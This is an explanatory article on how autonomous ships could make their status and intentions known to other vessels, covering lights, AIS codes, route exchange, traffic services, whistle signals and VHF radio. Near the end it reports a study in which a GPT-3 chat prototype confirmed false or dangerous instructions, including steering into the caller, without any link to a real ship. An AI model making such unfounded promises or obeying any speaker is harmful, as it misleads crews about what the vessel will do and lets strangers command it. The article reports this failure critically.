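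Under Rule 1, governments can prescribe additional signals for warships, convoys and fishing fleets. That list doesn't include autonomous ships, though special local rules could add a signal for them.

Two existing light signals are unsuitable as labels for autonomous ships. A ship that is "not under command" shows two red lights, one above the other, but this signal requires an exceptional circumstance, and having no crew is normal for an uncrewed ship. A ship "restricted in her ability to manoeuvre" shows red, white and red lights because the nature of its work restricts its movements. An uncrewed vessel with survey equipment in the water could qualify, but so could a crewed vessel doing the same job, and both would lose the status when the job ended.

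A US advisory committee once proposed adding "a self-propelled vessel while unmanned and operating autonomously" to the second category, according to a 2012 account cited by Miyoshi and colleagues. Ordinary power-driven ships would then have had to keep clear of such vessels. Miyoshi and colleagues object that COLREG generally requires the ship that can most easily get out of the way to do so. They would put an autonomous ship in this category only under exceptional conditions, such as a low top speed or sluggish handling.

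COLREG also has lights that mark a mode without giving the ship priority. A hovercraft shows a flashing yellow light while riding on its air cushion, but keeps the duties of a power-driven ship. A wing-in-ground craft, which flies just above the water, shows a flashing red light when taking off, landing or flying near the surface, and must then keep clear of all other vessels. The hovercraft light is probably the better model for autonomous ships, because it is shown only while the mode is active and leaves everyone's duties unchanged.

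A light would often come into view late. COLREG sets a minimum range of three miles for all-round lights on ships of 50 metres or more. Ships A and B in the earlier crossing approach each other at 17 knots. If A had a purple light with that range, B's officer might first see it less than 11 minutes before the ships would collide, by which time A should already have turned. By day, A would need a shape or some other mark.

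### What seafarers ask for

In early 2021, Hannaford and colleagues asked 223 licensed deck officers to compare existing rules with amended versions. Of these, 72.2% preferred a version that would require ships with nobody on board to show an extra all-round light, in a colour that COLREG doesn't already use for identification. This was the most popular of the 18 amendments, but in 13 of the comparisons officers most often chose the existing rule.

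In a follow-up question about the light's colour, 169 officers chose between purple (59.8%) and turquoise (40.2%). Many added that the light should flash and that the ship should also carry a shape by day. About half of the full sample preferred an amendment that would require autonomous ships to use special traffic lanes. Officers may therefore want to recognise these ships partly so that they can stay away from them.

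Miyoshi and colleagues collected answers from 130 respondents between November 2020 and February 2021. Of these, 125 (96.2%) wanted autonomous ships to broadcast a signal by AIS or similar means, which could distinguish fully automatic from remotely controlled operation. Only 89 (68.5%) wanted special lights or shapes. But the question was about how to identify autonomous ships, not whether to, so the 96% figure is weaker evidence of support for labels than it appears. Better evidence comes from a question about how autonomous ships should affect lookout, where 98 people (75.4%) chose the answer that they would first find out whether a ship was autonomous and then navigate accordingly.

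They also wanted information that no light could carry:

- 101 wanted to know how autonomous ships behave in heavy traffic.
- 93 wanted to know the design guidelines for the software.
- 87 wanted to know when the ships turn or slow down.

A label would be most useful to officers who had learned these things beforehand. Miyoshi and colleagues give an example from the open ocean, where a standard might require an autonomous ship to start avoiding a crewed ship at six miles. If an officer recognised an autonomous ship and saw it come closer than that without acting, they would know something was wrong and could move out of the way at once. If the ship were unmarked, they could not rule out that it was crewed and that its officer preferred to turn later.

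Both surveys have weaknesses. Hannaford and colleagues recruited officers through professional networks and personal contacts, and fewer than half of the people who began the long questionnaire finished it. Neither survey set out to reach leisure sailors or the crews of small fishing boats. Many of them have no AIS and would depend on the lights and shapes that the Kobe respondents wanted less often.

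Labels are less prominent when seafarers choose the subject themselves. Aalberg and Kongsvik's *How can maritime automation and autonomy be safely implemented?* (2026) analyses free-text answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. The 12 topics it identifies, listed in Norwegian SciTech News' *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026), include human override, backup systems, emergencies and loss of skill, but not the marking of ships. One officer was worried about how an autonomous ship would behave, and did not want to meet one in waves of over four metres if it didn't take the "bad weather route" that crewed ships use. The missing topic doesn't show that officers are indifferent to labels, because many of the answers were about automation on their own ships.

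Other Norwegian figures suggest that a label might at first make crews warier. In a 2023 survey, 2,016 bridge officers rated their trust in the automated systems already on board at 4.08 out of 5, according to Aalberg. Nearly 7,000 seafarers rated their trust in increased autonomy at 2.19. The second group was much broader, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Trust was lowest on domestic ferries, high-speed craft, small fishing vessels, and work and service vessels, whose crews are likely to meet autonomous ships along the coast.

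Some of this mistrust may have little to do with how autonomous ships manoeuvre. *Pride and mistrust*, an analysis of the 2,016 bridge officers, found that officers more committed to their profession trusted autonomy less, especially if they were young, though the model explained little of the overall variation in trust. Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology*, suggests that officers may fear that seamanship and their professional independence will count for less. Labelling a ship as autonomous would not remove that fear, and nor would good manoeuvres.

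### How navigators reacted in an experiment

*Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels* tested whether people act differently when they know, or suspect, that a vessel is autonomous. The study began with 110 questionnaires, 73 of them from cadets at the Portuguese naval academy. Most of the others came from naval personnel, and only five from people in merchant shipping. Each participant worked through four crossings, an overtaking and a head-on meeting. The other vessel was randomly assigned to be crewed, unmanned or of unknown control mode. Before each case, participants read the relevant rule and the expected procedure, so that differences in their knowledge of COLREG would matter less. They then reported when they would act and how they would change course and speed.

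In a later stage, 33 people met similar cases in a simulator that showed them how their manoeuvres affected CPA and TCPA. On average, they passed closer to crewed vessels than to autonomous ones or those of unknown status, and took longer before passing the autonomous and unknown vessels. The researchers suggest that the participants were giving themselves more time and space to assess an unfamiliar situation.

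The researchers found no evidence that participants with high and low confidence in autonomous ships made different decisions. The questionnaire group's average confidence was slightly positive, at 3.2 out of 5. The differences between the three kinds of vessel are uncertain. The researchers call a few of them statistically significant, but then say the results lack statistical significance because each case had too few participants. They show the size of the differences only in graphs. Experienced merchant officers might react less strongly, since the differences were larger among participants with less training.

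If the pattern is real, critics of labels are right that a label would lead other ships to keep further away. In open water this does little harm and may be sensible. In a strait, giving one ship extra room may leave less for another, and if the officer of a stand-on ship moves away early, that may cancel out the effect of the autonomous ship's own turn.

The results for vessels of unknown status suggest the opposite. As long as autonomous ships are rare, officers can reasonably assume that an unmarked ship has people on the bridge. As autonomous ships become more common, any unmarked ship could be one, and officers may start leaving extra room for all of them. Reliable labels would limit that caution to the ships that carry them. But if some autonomous ships had no label, or their labels often failed, officers still couldn't assume that an unmarked ship had people on the bridge.

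### Two uncrewed craft in the North Atlantic

CHIRP Maritime, which runs a confidential scheme for seafarers to report incidents, describes in *Collision Regulations and autonomous maritime vessels* how a large ship met two small uncrewed craft in the North Atlantic. The crew could detect both craft on radar and AIS from seven miles away, but struggled to see them by eye even in a mild sea. The first was directly ahead, with a closest point of approach of about half a mile.

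About 45 minutes later, the ship met the second craft, which was slightly smaller. The crew thought it was drifting. It was going to pass 0.2 miles away on their starboard side, so they turned to port to increase that distance to between 0.4 and 0.5 miles. As they approached, the craft sped up to about 5 knots and started to cross their bow at close range. They had to change course immediately to pass at a safe distance.

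Turning to port made sense if the craft was going to stay where it was. But if it was an ordinary power-driven vessel crossing from starboard, the large ship had to give way under Rule 15 and would normally have turned to starboard to pass behind it. The turn to port took the large ship towards the water the craft was about to enter. At 5 knots, the craft needed only six minutes to cover half a mile.

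The crew could measure the craft's position and speed, but they couldn't tell whether it had stopped for good, was waiting to continue a task or had paused to let them pass. They also couldn't tell whether software or a remote operator had set it moving, or whether either had detected their ship. The account omits how they knew the craft was uncrewed and whether they called it by radio. A label for autonomous mode would not have shown what the craft was about to do. At most, it might have made the crew less sure that a stationary craft would stay still.

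CHIRP Maritime advises crews to treat uncrewed vessels like any others, and not to pass closer to them just because they are small. Crews who are unsure of a vessel's intentions should call it on VHF, and even uncrewed vessels should answer. This advice doesn't rule out labelling autonomous ships, since it also tells crews to check AIS and official notices for autonomous vessels nearby.

### AIS codes and the position in 2026

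AIS usually reaches further than a light and works by day, but only people with a receiver can pick it up. Each position report from a large ship gives the ship's navigational status as one of 16 numbers. In the technical standard from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, 0 means under way using engine, for example, 2 means not under command and 3 means restricted manoeuvrability. While revising the standard, ITU asked IMO whether the numbers 9, 10 and 13 still had to stay in reserve, and noted that they could serve other purposes. In principle, one of them could have been used to mean "autonomous".

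The status field would be an awkward place for this information, because a ship can send only one status at a time. An autonomous ship that lost its engine would have to choose between "autonomous" and "not under command". A separate item would avoid this problem, but it would have to be in the position report, which a moving ship sends every few seconds. The ship sends details such as its name and type only every six minutes. If its mode were among those details, A and B could come 1.7 miles closer before B's officer learned that A had changed mode. Chart and radar displays would also need new software to show the "A".

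COLREG and the MASS Code don't require any of these labels. Hannaford and colleagues report that an IMO review of its rules, which ended in 2021, listed lights, shapes and sound signals among the possible gaps in COLREG for all four degrees of autonomy. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* gives a timetable for a mandatory code. The timetable includes a possible new chapter of SOLAS but no date for a decision on lights or AIS.

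Evidence from ships in service could still lead to a label. IMO is due to consider a framework for collecting experience with the Code at its December 2026 session, and the U.S. Coast Guard expects the data to show where the Code needs amendments or additions. CHIRP Maritime already asks mariners to record the AIS details of uncrewed vessels they meet and to report any departures from COLREG. But an officer who mistakes an unmarked autonomous ship for a badly handled crewed one won't report it as autonomous.

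## Sharing the planned route

An officer who knows that software is steering a nearby ship still has to work out where that ship is going. The autonomous ship's electronic chart usually shows its planned route as a line through a series of waypoints. In route exchange, the ship sends part of this route to other ships, which display it on their charts. Porathe argues in *Safety of autonomous shipping* that ships could use these shared routes to coordinate early and avoid the close encounters where COLREG applies.

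Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2023), of the Norwegian institute SINTEF, came to a similar view by looking at what the software needs. In *Improving safety of interactions between conventional and autonomous ships*, they point out that automatic controllers work best when designers can model the system well, and that crews on other ships will do things nobody modelled. After comparing technical, procedural and legal remedies, they favour having human operators assist the autonomous ship in the short term. In the longer term, they think the best remedy may be better exchange of information between ships, together with changes to COLREG. They did not run an experiment, so the evidence on route exchange comes mainly from trials with crewed ships.

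### From one chart to another

*Sea Traffic Management*, the final report of a European project called STM Validation, counts 311 ships that could exchange routes wherever they met. The exchange worked like this:

1. The officer on the sending ship activates a route on the electronic chart.
2. The chart system puts the next stretch of it, up to seven legs, into a message.
3. The ship's AIS broadcasts the message to every ship in radio range.
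4. The chart on a receiving ship draws the stretch as a line.
5. A second layer marks where the two ships will meet if both keep to their routes.

Officers had to enter and send the waypoints by hand. The Dutch waterways agency reviewed seven European projects and concluded that crews wouldn't have time for this in a tight encounter (Rijkswaterstaat, 2022). An autonomous ship could send its route automatically, because its software already stores the route.

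To predict the meeting point, a computer has to simulate both ships moving along their routes and find the moment when they are closest. The formula for the closest point of approach (CPA) only works for straight courses, but the computer can split the time ahead into intervals wherever either ship reaches a waypoint, apply the formula to each interval and keep the smallest distance. If the formula puts the closest point outside an interval, the smallest distance within that interval is at its start or end.

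Suppose ships A and B are on course to collide in 20 minutes, but B's planned route turns north at a waypoint two miles ahead. B reaches the waypoint after ten minutes, when the ships are 2.8 miles apart. Both ships then head north at the same speed, so they stay 2.8 miles apart. Before the turn, A's radar shows a closest point of approach (CPA) of zero, while the shared route gives 2.8 miles.

A ship's predicted position also depends on its speed. Two existing AIS route formats don't include an arrival time for each waypoint, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Definition study on Intention sharing* (2024), so a receiving ship has to estimate the timing. An error of one knot in the estimated speed shifts the predicted position by about 300 metres in ten minutes.

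The 2024 study proposes a stricter message for inland vessels. Each waypoint has a position, a heading and an arrival time, and there must be enough waypoints that straight lines between them stay within five metres of the vessel's path. The vessel resends the message at least once a minute, and immediately if anything changes. Receivers discard a message once it is two minutes old. A vessel that no longer has a plan to share broadcasts a cancellation and repeats it twice within the next minute.

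### A route, a manoeuvre and a promise

An officer usually plans a route before knowing what traffic the ship will meet. In the crossing, A's planned route might run straight north for ten miles. When A turns 30° to starboard to pass behind B, the published route doesn't change. B's officer sees A leave it and can't tell from the chart how far A will go or when it will return. The planned route is therefore least useful while A is giving way, unless A also sends the avoiding manoeuvre.

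In the *St. Germain* collision, too, a shared route would have corrected the pilot's mistake about where the ferry was going only if it had included the ferry's detour along the outside of the traffic lanes.

The message in Rijkswaterstaat's 2024 design covers ten minutes at most, so it describes something closer to a manoeuvre than a voyage plan. By comparison, seven legs of five miles each would take a ship at 12 knots nearly three hours. The message also includes a reliability label. The label is "high" if a track pilot, a device that follows a line on the chart, is steering the vessel, and "very high" if the device also controls the engine. If a person is following a suggested route, the label is "medium" at best.

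An autonomous ship that controls its own rudder and engine would qualify for "very high". But the label measures how closely the ship is following its planned route, and the software might change that route a minute later to avoid a fishing boat. Some of the planners described earlier recalculate once a minute and others ten times a second. The route shown on other ships' charts would keep shifting if the ship broadcast every small revision, but would soon be wrong if it broadcast only the original. The ship would probably have to wait until it had committed to a manoeuvre before broadcasting it, and then avoid changing it for minor gains.

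Under the 2024 design, a vessel broadcasts its messages to everyone and gets no information about who received them or how they were used. According to the study, a sender "should never assume they are received". An agreement between two ships requires some kind of reply, by radio or through a negotiated manoeuvre. Without one, an officer should treat a broadcast route or manoeuvre as a forecast rather than a promise.

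### Twenty-four navigators and six scenarios

The main maritime experiment on route exchange, *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2020), put 24 experienced navigators in bridge simulators. The researchers ran six traffic scenarios, developed by experts, with and without route exchange. Route exchange let a navigator see the next seven waypoints of a cooperating ship's route and a predicted meeting point. The researchers measured the distances between ships, checked the manoeuvres against COLREG, and collected the navigators' opinions in questionnaires and group discussions.

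Participants generally trusted the information, and most used it to help them decide what to do. But breaches of COLREG were more frequent when they had it.

The crossing of A and B illustrates one possible reason. A must give way, but its officer can see that B's route bends away and that the ships will pass 2.8 miles apart, so the officer may decide not to give way. Alternatively, navigators may have made sensible early adjustments that didn't fit the rules but did no harm at long range. A total count of breaches can't distinguish these explanations, which have very different consequences for safety.

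Rijkswaterstaat's review of the project's reports suggests that route exchange tended to improve safety when navigators used it to plan at longer range. In dense, regulated traffic with little room, the project couldn't show directly that route exchange made ships safer. The risks listed in the review include over-reliance, misreading, and assuming that a "route" is the same as an "intention". These risks were greatest at close range.

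### Intention sharing on Dutch rivers

Inland shipping is a good place to test automatic route sharing because many vessels already have track pilots. Rijkswaterstaat estimated that about 600 would be installed by the end of 2022. It commissioned the research institute MARIN to study whether skippers would benefit from seeing the routes that other vessels' track pilots were set to follow.

Six skippers took part, all with more than 15 years of experience. They worked in two groups of three, each skipper on a separate simulator, and sailed eight scenarios on the river Waal and in Rotterdam. The scenarios included crossings, a bridge passage, a drifting vessel and fog, and the skippers had between 4 and 11 minutes before each conflict. Track pilots from three manufacturers steered, while the skippers set the speed by hand and could take over. In five scenarios only one group could see other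 vessels' routes, and in the other three both groups could.

Skippers who saw the routes gave them average ratings of 5.7 for usefulness and 5.6 for benefit to safety on a scale of 1 to 7. The usefulness rating was 7 in fog but only 4 in a busy river bend, where the lines overlapped. The observers saw skippers act earlier in some cases and use the radio less. In the older projects, by contrast, route exchange did not significantly reduce radio calls.

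The simulations also produced several dangerous situations:

- Some skippers waited for another vessel to respond to their shared route while its skipper was waiting for them.
- Some changed their own route only shortly before meeting another vessel.
- Track pilots sometimes strayed from the line, and skippers noticed too late.

In one scenario, skippers resolved a conflict without using the radio, less than a minute before they would have met. Rijkswaterstaat presents this as a sign that shared routes help people anticipate. But the skippers may equally have left the decision very late because they could see each other's routes.

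The observers also suspected that skippers were more willing to break priority rules when routes were visible, perhaps because they felt safer. MARIN's *Exploring the advantages of 'intention sharing' along the inland waterways* (2023) calls this risk compensation and mentions skippers who wrongly assumed others would keep clear of their planned route. This fits the increase in COLREG breaches that Aylward and colleagues found, but the Dutch evidence is an impression from a few simulator runs.

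With three skippers in each group, one person's habits could account for a difference between conditions. Only people who could see the routes gave ratings, so there are no ratings of sailing without them for comparison. The skippers also had to learn three different displays in a few hours, and some equipment failed. Some of the confusion might disappear with practice and a common design. Skippers would probably still wait for the other vessel to move, because better equipment doesn't settle who should act.

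### What changes if the other ship is autonomous

In all of these experiments, people chose the routes and decided when to abandon them. A vessel on a track pilot is partly comparable to an autonomous ship, since a machine keeps it on a published route, but its skipper still has to deal with the traffic. The results can't show whether officers would trust a route more or less if they knew software had chosen it, or how they would respond if the software revised its route during an encounter.

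Few researchers have studied autonomous ships sharing their planned routes with crewed ships. *Collaborative collision avoidance for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Akdağ, Solnør and Johansen, 2022) found very few studies that considered information exchange, and those usually covered only autonomous ships communicating with each other by AIS. *Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic* (Mahipala, Tran and colleagues, 2026) simulated an uncrewed vessel collaborating with a crewed one, but used a statistical model in place of a human crew.

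The autonomous ship would also receive routes from crewed ships, and its designers must decide how much weight to give them. Software that treated a received route as certain would repeat the navigators' over-reliance, while ignoring the route would discard useful evidence of how the other ship will move at a bend in a channel. A cautious design could use a received route as a reason for the ship to act earlier, but never as a reason not to give way when it otherwise would have to.

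### When the line is wrong or missing

The worst case in the crossing of A and B can happen even when all the equipment works. A's officer sees that B's planned route turns north and decides not to give way. B is autonomous, and its software postpones the turn at the waypoint because B is the stand-on ship under COLREG. Both ships therefore continue towards the collision point. If A's officer realises this after ten minutes, a turn will leave only about half as much room as it would have at the start.

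B could reduce the danger by sending a new route as soon as it decided to hold its course. But A's officer might not look at the chart again. The systems in the Dutch study gave no special alert when another vessel's route changed, and Rijkswaterstaat recommends research into how to provide one.

A shared route can also go out of date when a person takes over. In the simulations, a vessel stopped sharing its route when its skipper switched to manual steering. This avoided showing others a false route, but it also removed the information when they might need it. The skippers asked for the display to show at least the vessel's heading then. Under the 2024 design, if the cancellation doesn't arrive, the old route can stay on other vessels' screens for up to two minutes. In that time, two inland vessels approaching head-on at 15 km/h each would come a kilometre closer.

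A malicious sender could invent a route or replace a genuine one. Radar shows where a ship is and where it has been, so a receiver could use it to detect a false route that starts in the wrong place, but not one that matches the ship's movement as far as the next waypoint and then shows a turn the ship won't make. Rijkswaterstaat wants receivers to be able to check that a message is authentic, but the AIS message it specifies has no field for a digital signature. Its proposed internet hub, however, requires senders to log in.

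Even genuine routes are hard to follow when the screen shows many of them. In the busy river bend, skippers struggled to tell which line belonged to which vessel. Letting skippers hide lines would reduce the clutter, but they might hide a route that was about to change. Showing only the routes that would bring vessels close together would be better, provided the software predicted those encounters correctly.

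Boats without the equipment have no route line on the chart, and an officer studying the chart may overlook them. The skippers raised this concern in interviews because matching the vessels outside with those on the screen takes time. The simulations couldn't test it because every vessel in them shared its route. People in boats without the equipment can't see an autonomous ship's route either, so the ship still has to make large, early turns for them. The 2024 study suggests that phone apps could send routes to leisure sailors, but using its internet hub would be voluntary and mobile coverage on waterways is patchy.

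A simple measure of how far others can rely on a ship's shared route is how much of its actual track stays close to the route it broadcast. STM BALT SAFE, a Baltic project, planned to calculate this for each ship. For autonomous ships, the same measure, calculated separately for encounters and open water, would be more informative than a reliability label that the ship assigns to itself.

### What VDES adds

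AIS has little capacity and becomes congested in busy waters. In one European project, it proved too fragile for exchanging routes, and the developers moved the service to an internet-based system. VDES includes AIS and adds a channel for short application messages, a data link that connects ships with each other and with the shore, and a satellite link. It can also authenticate data, which would help receivers reject a route from an impostor, although a genuine sender may still not follow the route it shared.

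A route is a small message, and an earlier European project calculated that most communication systems could send it in under a second, even at peak demand. The project still judged VDES the best fit because that system was designed for communication between ships as well as with the shore.

IMO adopted amendments to SOLAS in May 2026 that allow ships to carry VDES instead of AIS. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), the amendments enter into force on 1 January 2028, and carrying VDES will remain voluntary. A ship with only AIS could still receive a VDES ship's AIS broadcasts, but not a route sent over the new VDES data link. For some years, an autonomous ship would therefore have to send its route over both systems or accept that many ships won't see it.

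Rijkswaterstaat left VDES out of its 2024 design because few vessels had it. It said uptake was slow partly because VDES lacked a compelling application. Route exchange could be that application, but a shipowner gains little from sending routes until other ships can display them. Owners of autonomous ships have more reason to start sending them before then, because they need other crews to understand their vessels.

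### The role of traffic services ashore

Many busy ports and straits have a vessel traffic service, a shore centre that monitors ships and gives them information, advice and instructions. Its operators can often see more traffic than any one ship can. In earlier European trials, they could send a suggested route to a ship's chart for the officer to accept or reject. Interreg Baltic Sea Region's *Safety of Navigation in the Baltic Sea by Sea Traffic Management* describes digital services through which tankers exchanged voyage plans with shore centres.

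A traffic service could use an autonomous ship's route to spot a conflict well before the ships meet. Mol and van der Drift (2026), in *Dataset for "Charting shared intentions"*, interviewed four Dutch traffic operators, who often lacked clear information about what vessels intended. The operators thought shared routes could help them anticipate what vessels would do and reduce routine calls, as long as the information was reliable and didn't clutter the screen. Participants in an earlier European trial, however, expected a better service but more work for the operators.

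IALA's *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024), a guideline from the international body for aids to navigation, recommends that vessel traffic service (VTS) centres be able to receive ships' planned routes by voice or as data. It also recommends that the centres know at all times who is in command of each ship and how to reach that person. This would help when control of a ship moves between its bridge and a remote operations centre, a change that other ships can't see.

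On a shared radio channel, officers on every ship can hear both sides of an exchange. If a traffic service instead sends an autonomous ship a new route as data, the officer on a nearby ship hears nothing, and the turn may surprise them. IALA therefore suggests that operators may have to send the data and speak on the radio at the same time.

The guideline also covers the loss of the link between a ship and its remote operations centre. The centre should still be able to inform the traffic service, which could then warn others. In the earlier example, when B lost its link and stopped in front of A, the traffic service could have told A's officer why by radio. The same call would also have reached a sailor with only a handheld radio. But traffic services cover limited areas, and the ship that met two uncrewed craft in the North Atlantic would have had none to call.

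## Signals, displays and conversation between ships

Officers can also learn what another ship is doing from its whistle, its lights or a voice on the radio. These channels need less equipment than route exchange, and COLREG already defines a small set of signals that trained officers know. An autonomous ship has to send these signals at the right moment and recognise them from other ships.

### Whistle and light signals in Rule 34

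| Signal | Meaning | When a ship uses it |
|---|---|---|
| One short blast | I am turning to starboard | In sight of another ship, when manoeuvring under the rules |
| Two short blasts | I am turning to port | The same |
| Three short blasts | My engines are running astern | The same |
| Five or more short, rapid blasts | I don't understand you, or I doubt that you are doing enough to avoid a collision | In sight of an approaching ship |
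| Two prolonged blasts, then one or two short | I want to overtake on your starboard side (one) or port side (two) | In a narrow channel, when the ship ahead has to make room |
| One prolonged blast | I am nearing a bend | Where something may hide other ships |

A short blast lasts about one second and a prolonged blast four to six seconds. IALACOLREG's *Rule 34* requires a power-driven ship to sound the signals for turning and going astern whenever they apply. According to Nautical Know How's *Rule 34*, the ship may also flash a light the same number of times and repeat the flashes during the manoeuvre.

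Western Australian Legislation's *Prevention of Collisions at Sea Regulations 1983* (1983), which reproduces COLREG, defines ships as "in sight" only when one can be observed visually from the other, so a radar echo isn't enough. To know when to sound one blast, an autonomous ship therefore needs cameras. Its software also has to determine whether a person could see the other ship, because the infrared camera in Porathe's fog example would pick up a ship that no officer could see.

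Rule 34 has no signal for slowing down, the manoeuvre that other crews find hardest to see. Three blasts mean that the engines are running astern, so a ship that slows from 12 knots to 6 by reducing engine power sounds no signal.

The signals also have a short range. Under COLREG, the largest ships' whistles must carry about two miles, and a light used for these signals must be visible at five miles. In the earlier crossing, ships A and B start 5.7 miles apart. If A turns at once, as it should, B's officer won't hear the blast and may not see the flash. If neither ship turns, they are seven minutes from a collision when they are two miles apart.

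With the turning signals, a ship announces what it is doing and the other ship need not reply. Under the US inland rules, however, one short blast between ships meeting or crossing within half a mile of each other means "I intend to leave you on my port side", and the other ship repeats the blast if it agrees, according to OpenJurist's *33 USC 2034*. An autonomous ship entering those waters has to change both what it means by a blast and how it responds to one.

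Recognising sound signals is probably harder than sending them. An autonomous ship needs microphones that work in wind and engine noise, and software that can count the blasts, tell short from prolonged ones and work out which ship they came from. Sound takes about 11 seconds to travel two miles, so the other ship may be well into its turn when the blast arrives.

An officer who sounds five blasts at an autonomous ship may be signalling that they don't understand what it is doing. According to *Maneuvering and Warning Signals*, a US naval training text, a ship in doubt must give this signal immediately. On hearing it, the autonomous ship could alert its remote operator and check whether a larger turn would make its intention clearer. It could also sound five blasts if the give-way ship still shows no sign of acting.

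Crews may use the whistle, or horn, less than the rules suggest. *Automation Transparency For Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Through Conversational User Interfaces* (Hodne and Skåden, 2022) describes a visit of several hours to a ship's bridge, where the captains ranked movement as the most important way to communicate, followed by VHF radio and then the horn. The captains gave the impression that they used the horn only as a last resort. An officer with the same habits might mistake an autonomous ship's routine single blast for an alarm.

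### Displays for people without electronic charts

A person in a small boat may have neither a radio nor a chart display. Porathe's concept paper *Your friendly and communicative MASS* (2021) suggests electronic, visual and regulatory measures to make autonomous ships understandable to people on fishing boats and leisure craft as well as conventional ships. Hodne and Skåden illustrate one visual idea, an urban ferry with animated signs on its superstructure that show its status and intention. They present it as a proposal and did not test it on boaters.

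*Automation transparency in the maritime domain* (2022), a master's thesis from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), describes a user test in virtual reality of separate external displays for leisure-boat drivers and for passengers. The results suggested that such displays could ease the introduction of autonomous vessels, and that a display should give both status and intention because people need more information from an autonomous vessel than from a conventional one. The thesis calls the results promising but says real-life tests are still necessary. Sun glare, spray and the work of steering a small boat could all make a display harder to read at sea than in a headset.

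One obstacle to written messages is the size of the lettering. At half a nautical mile, a person with normal eyesight can just make out letters about 1.35 metres tall, in good light and from a steady boat. Written messages therefore suit a ferry crossing a canal better than a cargo ship at sea. Arrows and moving lights could be simpler and larger, but they would have to look different from the navigation lights that COLREG prescribes.

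A sign also can't easily show whom it is for. Suppose a ferry displays "I have seen you" to a kayak, and a rowing boat is just behind the kayak. The rower may think the ferry has detected both boats. "Stopping for traffic ahead" is a safer message because it is true for anyone who reads it.

### Why crews use VHF and why authorities warn against it

VHF radio lets an officer ask another ship a question and get an answer within seconds. It is especially useful in coastal waters, where traffic is dense and the rules may leave room for doubt. At a vessel traffic service, Hodne and Skåden heard the crews of a small fishing vessel and a larger ship agree in Norwegian on which side to pass. The conversation kept everyone else off the channel for about half a minute, and anyone who didn't know Norwegian couldn't understand it.

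At least two misunderstandings occurred during the same visit, and such misunderstandings happened daily. Hodne and Skåden also cite Nilsson's study of 168 hours of radio traffic between ships and a traffic service. Misunderstandings were rare in that study, although crews seldom used the standard English phrases that IMO publishes for such communication. Both findings can be true if an operator handles hundreds of calls.

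The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2022), in *MGN 324 (M+F) Amendment 2*, warns that using VHF to avoid a collision "is not always helpful and may even prove to be dangerous". Its guidance describes several collisions:

- In a case published in 2002, two ships were approaching each other in fog. One crew proposed passing "red to red", or port side to port side, and the other agreed. The caller had meant starboard to starboard.
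- In a case published in 2006, a crew agreed to pass starboard to starboard with someone who turned out to be on a different ship from the one approaching.
- In 2014, officers on a bulk carrier and a container ship relied on VHF to negotiate a manoeuvre contrary to COLREG, in open sea with little traffic. They didn't speak English, and an officer who took over the watch on one ship couldn't understand what they had agreed.

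Officers can also lose time trying to make contact when they should be turning. Transport Malta's *Information Notice 34* gives the same warning, and adds that identifying a ship without AIS may be difficult at night or when more than two vessels are in radio range. AIS helps by supplying a name, but the UK agency doesn't think this removes the danger. In 1995, a judge thought a radio conversation had very probably contributed to a collision by distracting the officers from their radar. Software can talk and monitor the radar at once, but the officer it is talking to still has to divide their attention.

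*The use of VHF radio to Reduce Uncertainty in Marine Encounters*, an older article that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009, objects that an earlier British notice focused on haphazard use of VHF and would discourage a valuable aid to navigation. CHIRP Maritime's advice to call an uncrewed vessel when its intentions are unclear also appears at first to conflict with the official warnings.

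The 2006 case suggests a way to reconcile them. The agreement required one of the ships to turn contrary to COLREG. The agency says that if the agreed turn had complied with COLREG, the ships would have passed clear even though the crew was talking to the wrong ship. Asking whether a ship is about to give way is therefore much less risky than agreeing that it won't.

### A chat program that agreed too easily

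Remote operators can answer the radio for an autonomous ship, but an operator responsible for six ships might have to listen to six radios. Hodne and Skåden built a prototype that used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, to answer in the operator's place. They wrote a short description of an imaginary ship, *Automat Express*, including its destination, its position relative to the user's ship and its plan to slow down and pass behind. The program used this description to answer questions in a chat window, which appeared over a still image of an electronic chart. Users could type or speak. A button for calling a human operator was visible but didn't work.

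Seven ship officers tried a scenario adapted from the collision between *Scot Carrier* and *Karin Høj*, and two traffic-service operators tried one adapted from the *Godafoss* accident. Eight of the nine felt they understood the situation by the end. They gave the program 67.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. On a scale of 0 to 4, their average agreement was 3.2 that most people would learn to use the program quickly, but only 2 that they felt very confident using it.

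The transcripts are more worrying than the scores. One officer asked *Automat Express* to stay 0.3 nautical miles away. The speech recogniser transcribed this as 70.3, and the program confirmed that it would keep that distance. The same officer had earlier typed "x" instead of a number, and the program had confirmed that it would stay "x nm" away. Another officer told it to turn to port, steer 280 degrees and increase to full speed, and it accepted each instruction. He laughed and said that he had indirectly told the ship to crash into him.

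None of these promises had any effect, because the program wasn't connected to a ship. On a real ship with the same design, the promises would be false. If the program could carry them out, a stranger could steer the ship by talking to it. Hodne and Skåden suggest that remote operators could approve important changes while small ones go through automatically, but they recognise that operators might receive too many requests or rely too heavily on the automation.

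*Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships* (Hodne, Skåden and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the work, which used spoken replies in a ship simulator. According to *AI in marine radio* (Boerger, 2025), the researchers compared the prototype with a human officer in the same scenario. Participants trusted the prototype less than the officer. Hodne and colleagues attribute this partly to wrong answers, which the prototype gave because it still wasn't connected to a navigation system. The voice also lacked human intonation, and participants felt that the system couldn't collaborate.

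Developers should connect the program to the planner, which would make its answers trustworthy, before giving it a more natural voice. A more natural voice would probably make people trust the answers more, whether or not they were correct.

### Newer voice systems

Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, so GPT-3's repetitive answers are a poor guide to what a current system could do. *AI-Driven Conversational Voice Communication for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, by Kim, Ku and colleagues, describes a system that works over VHF radio without an internet connection. It filters the radio sound, converts it to text, and finds the most similar scenario in a prepared collection. It then gives that scenario and AIS data to a language model, which writes a reply that the system speaks over the radio.

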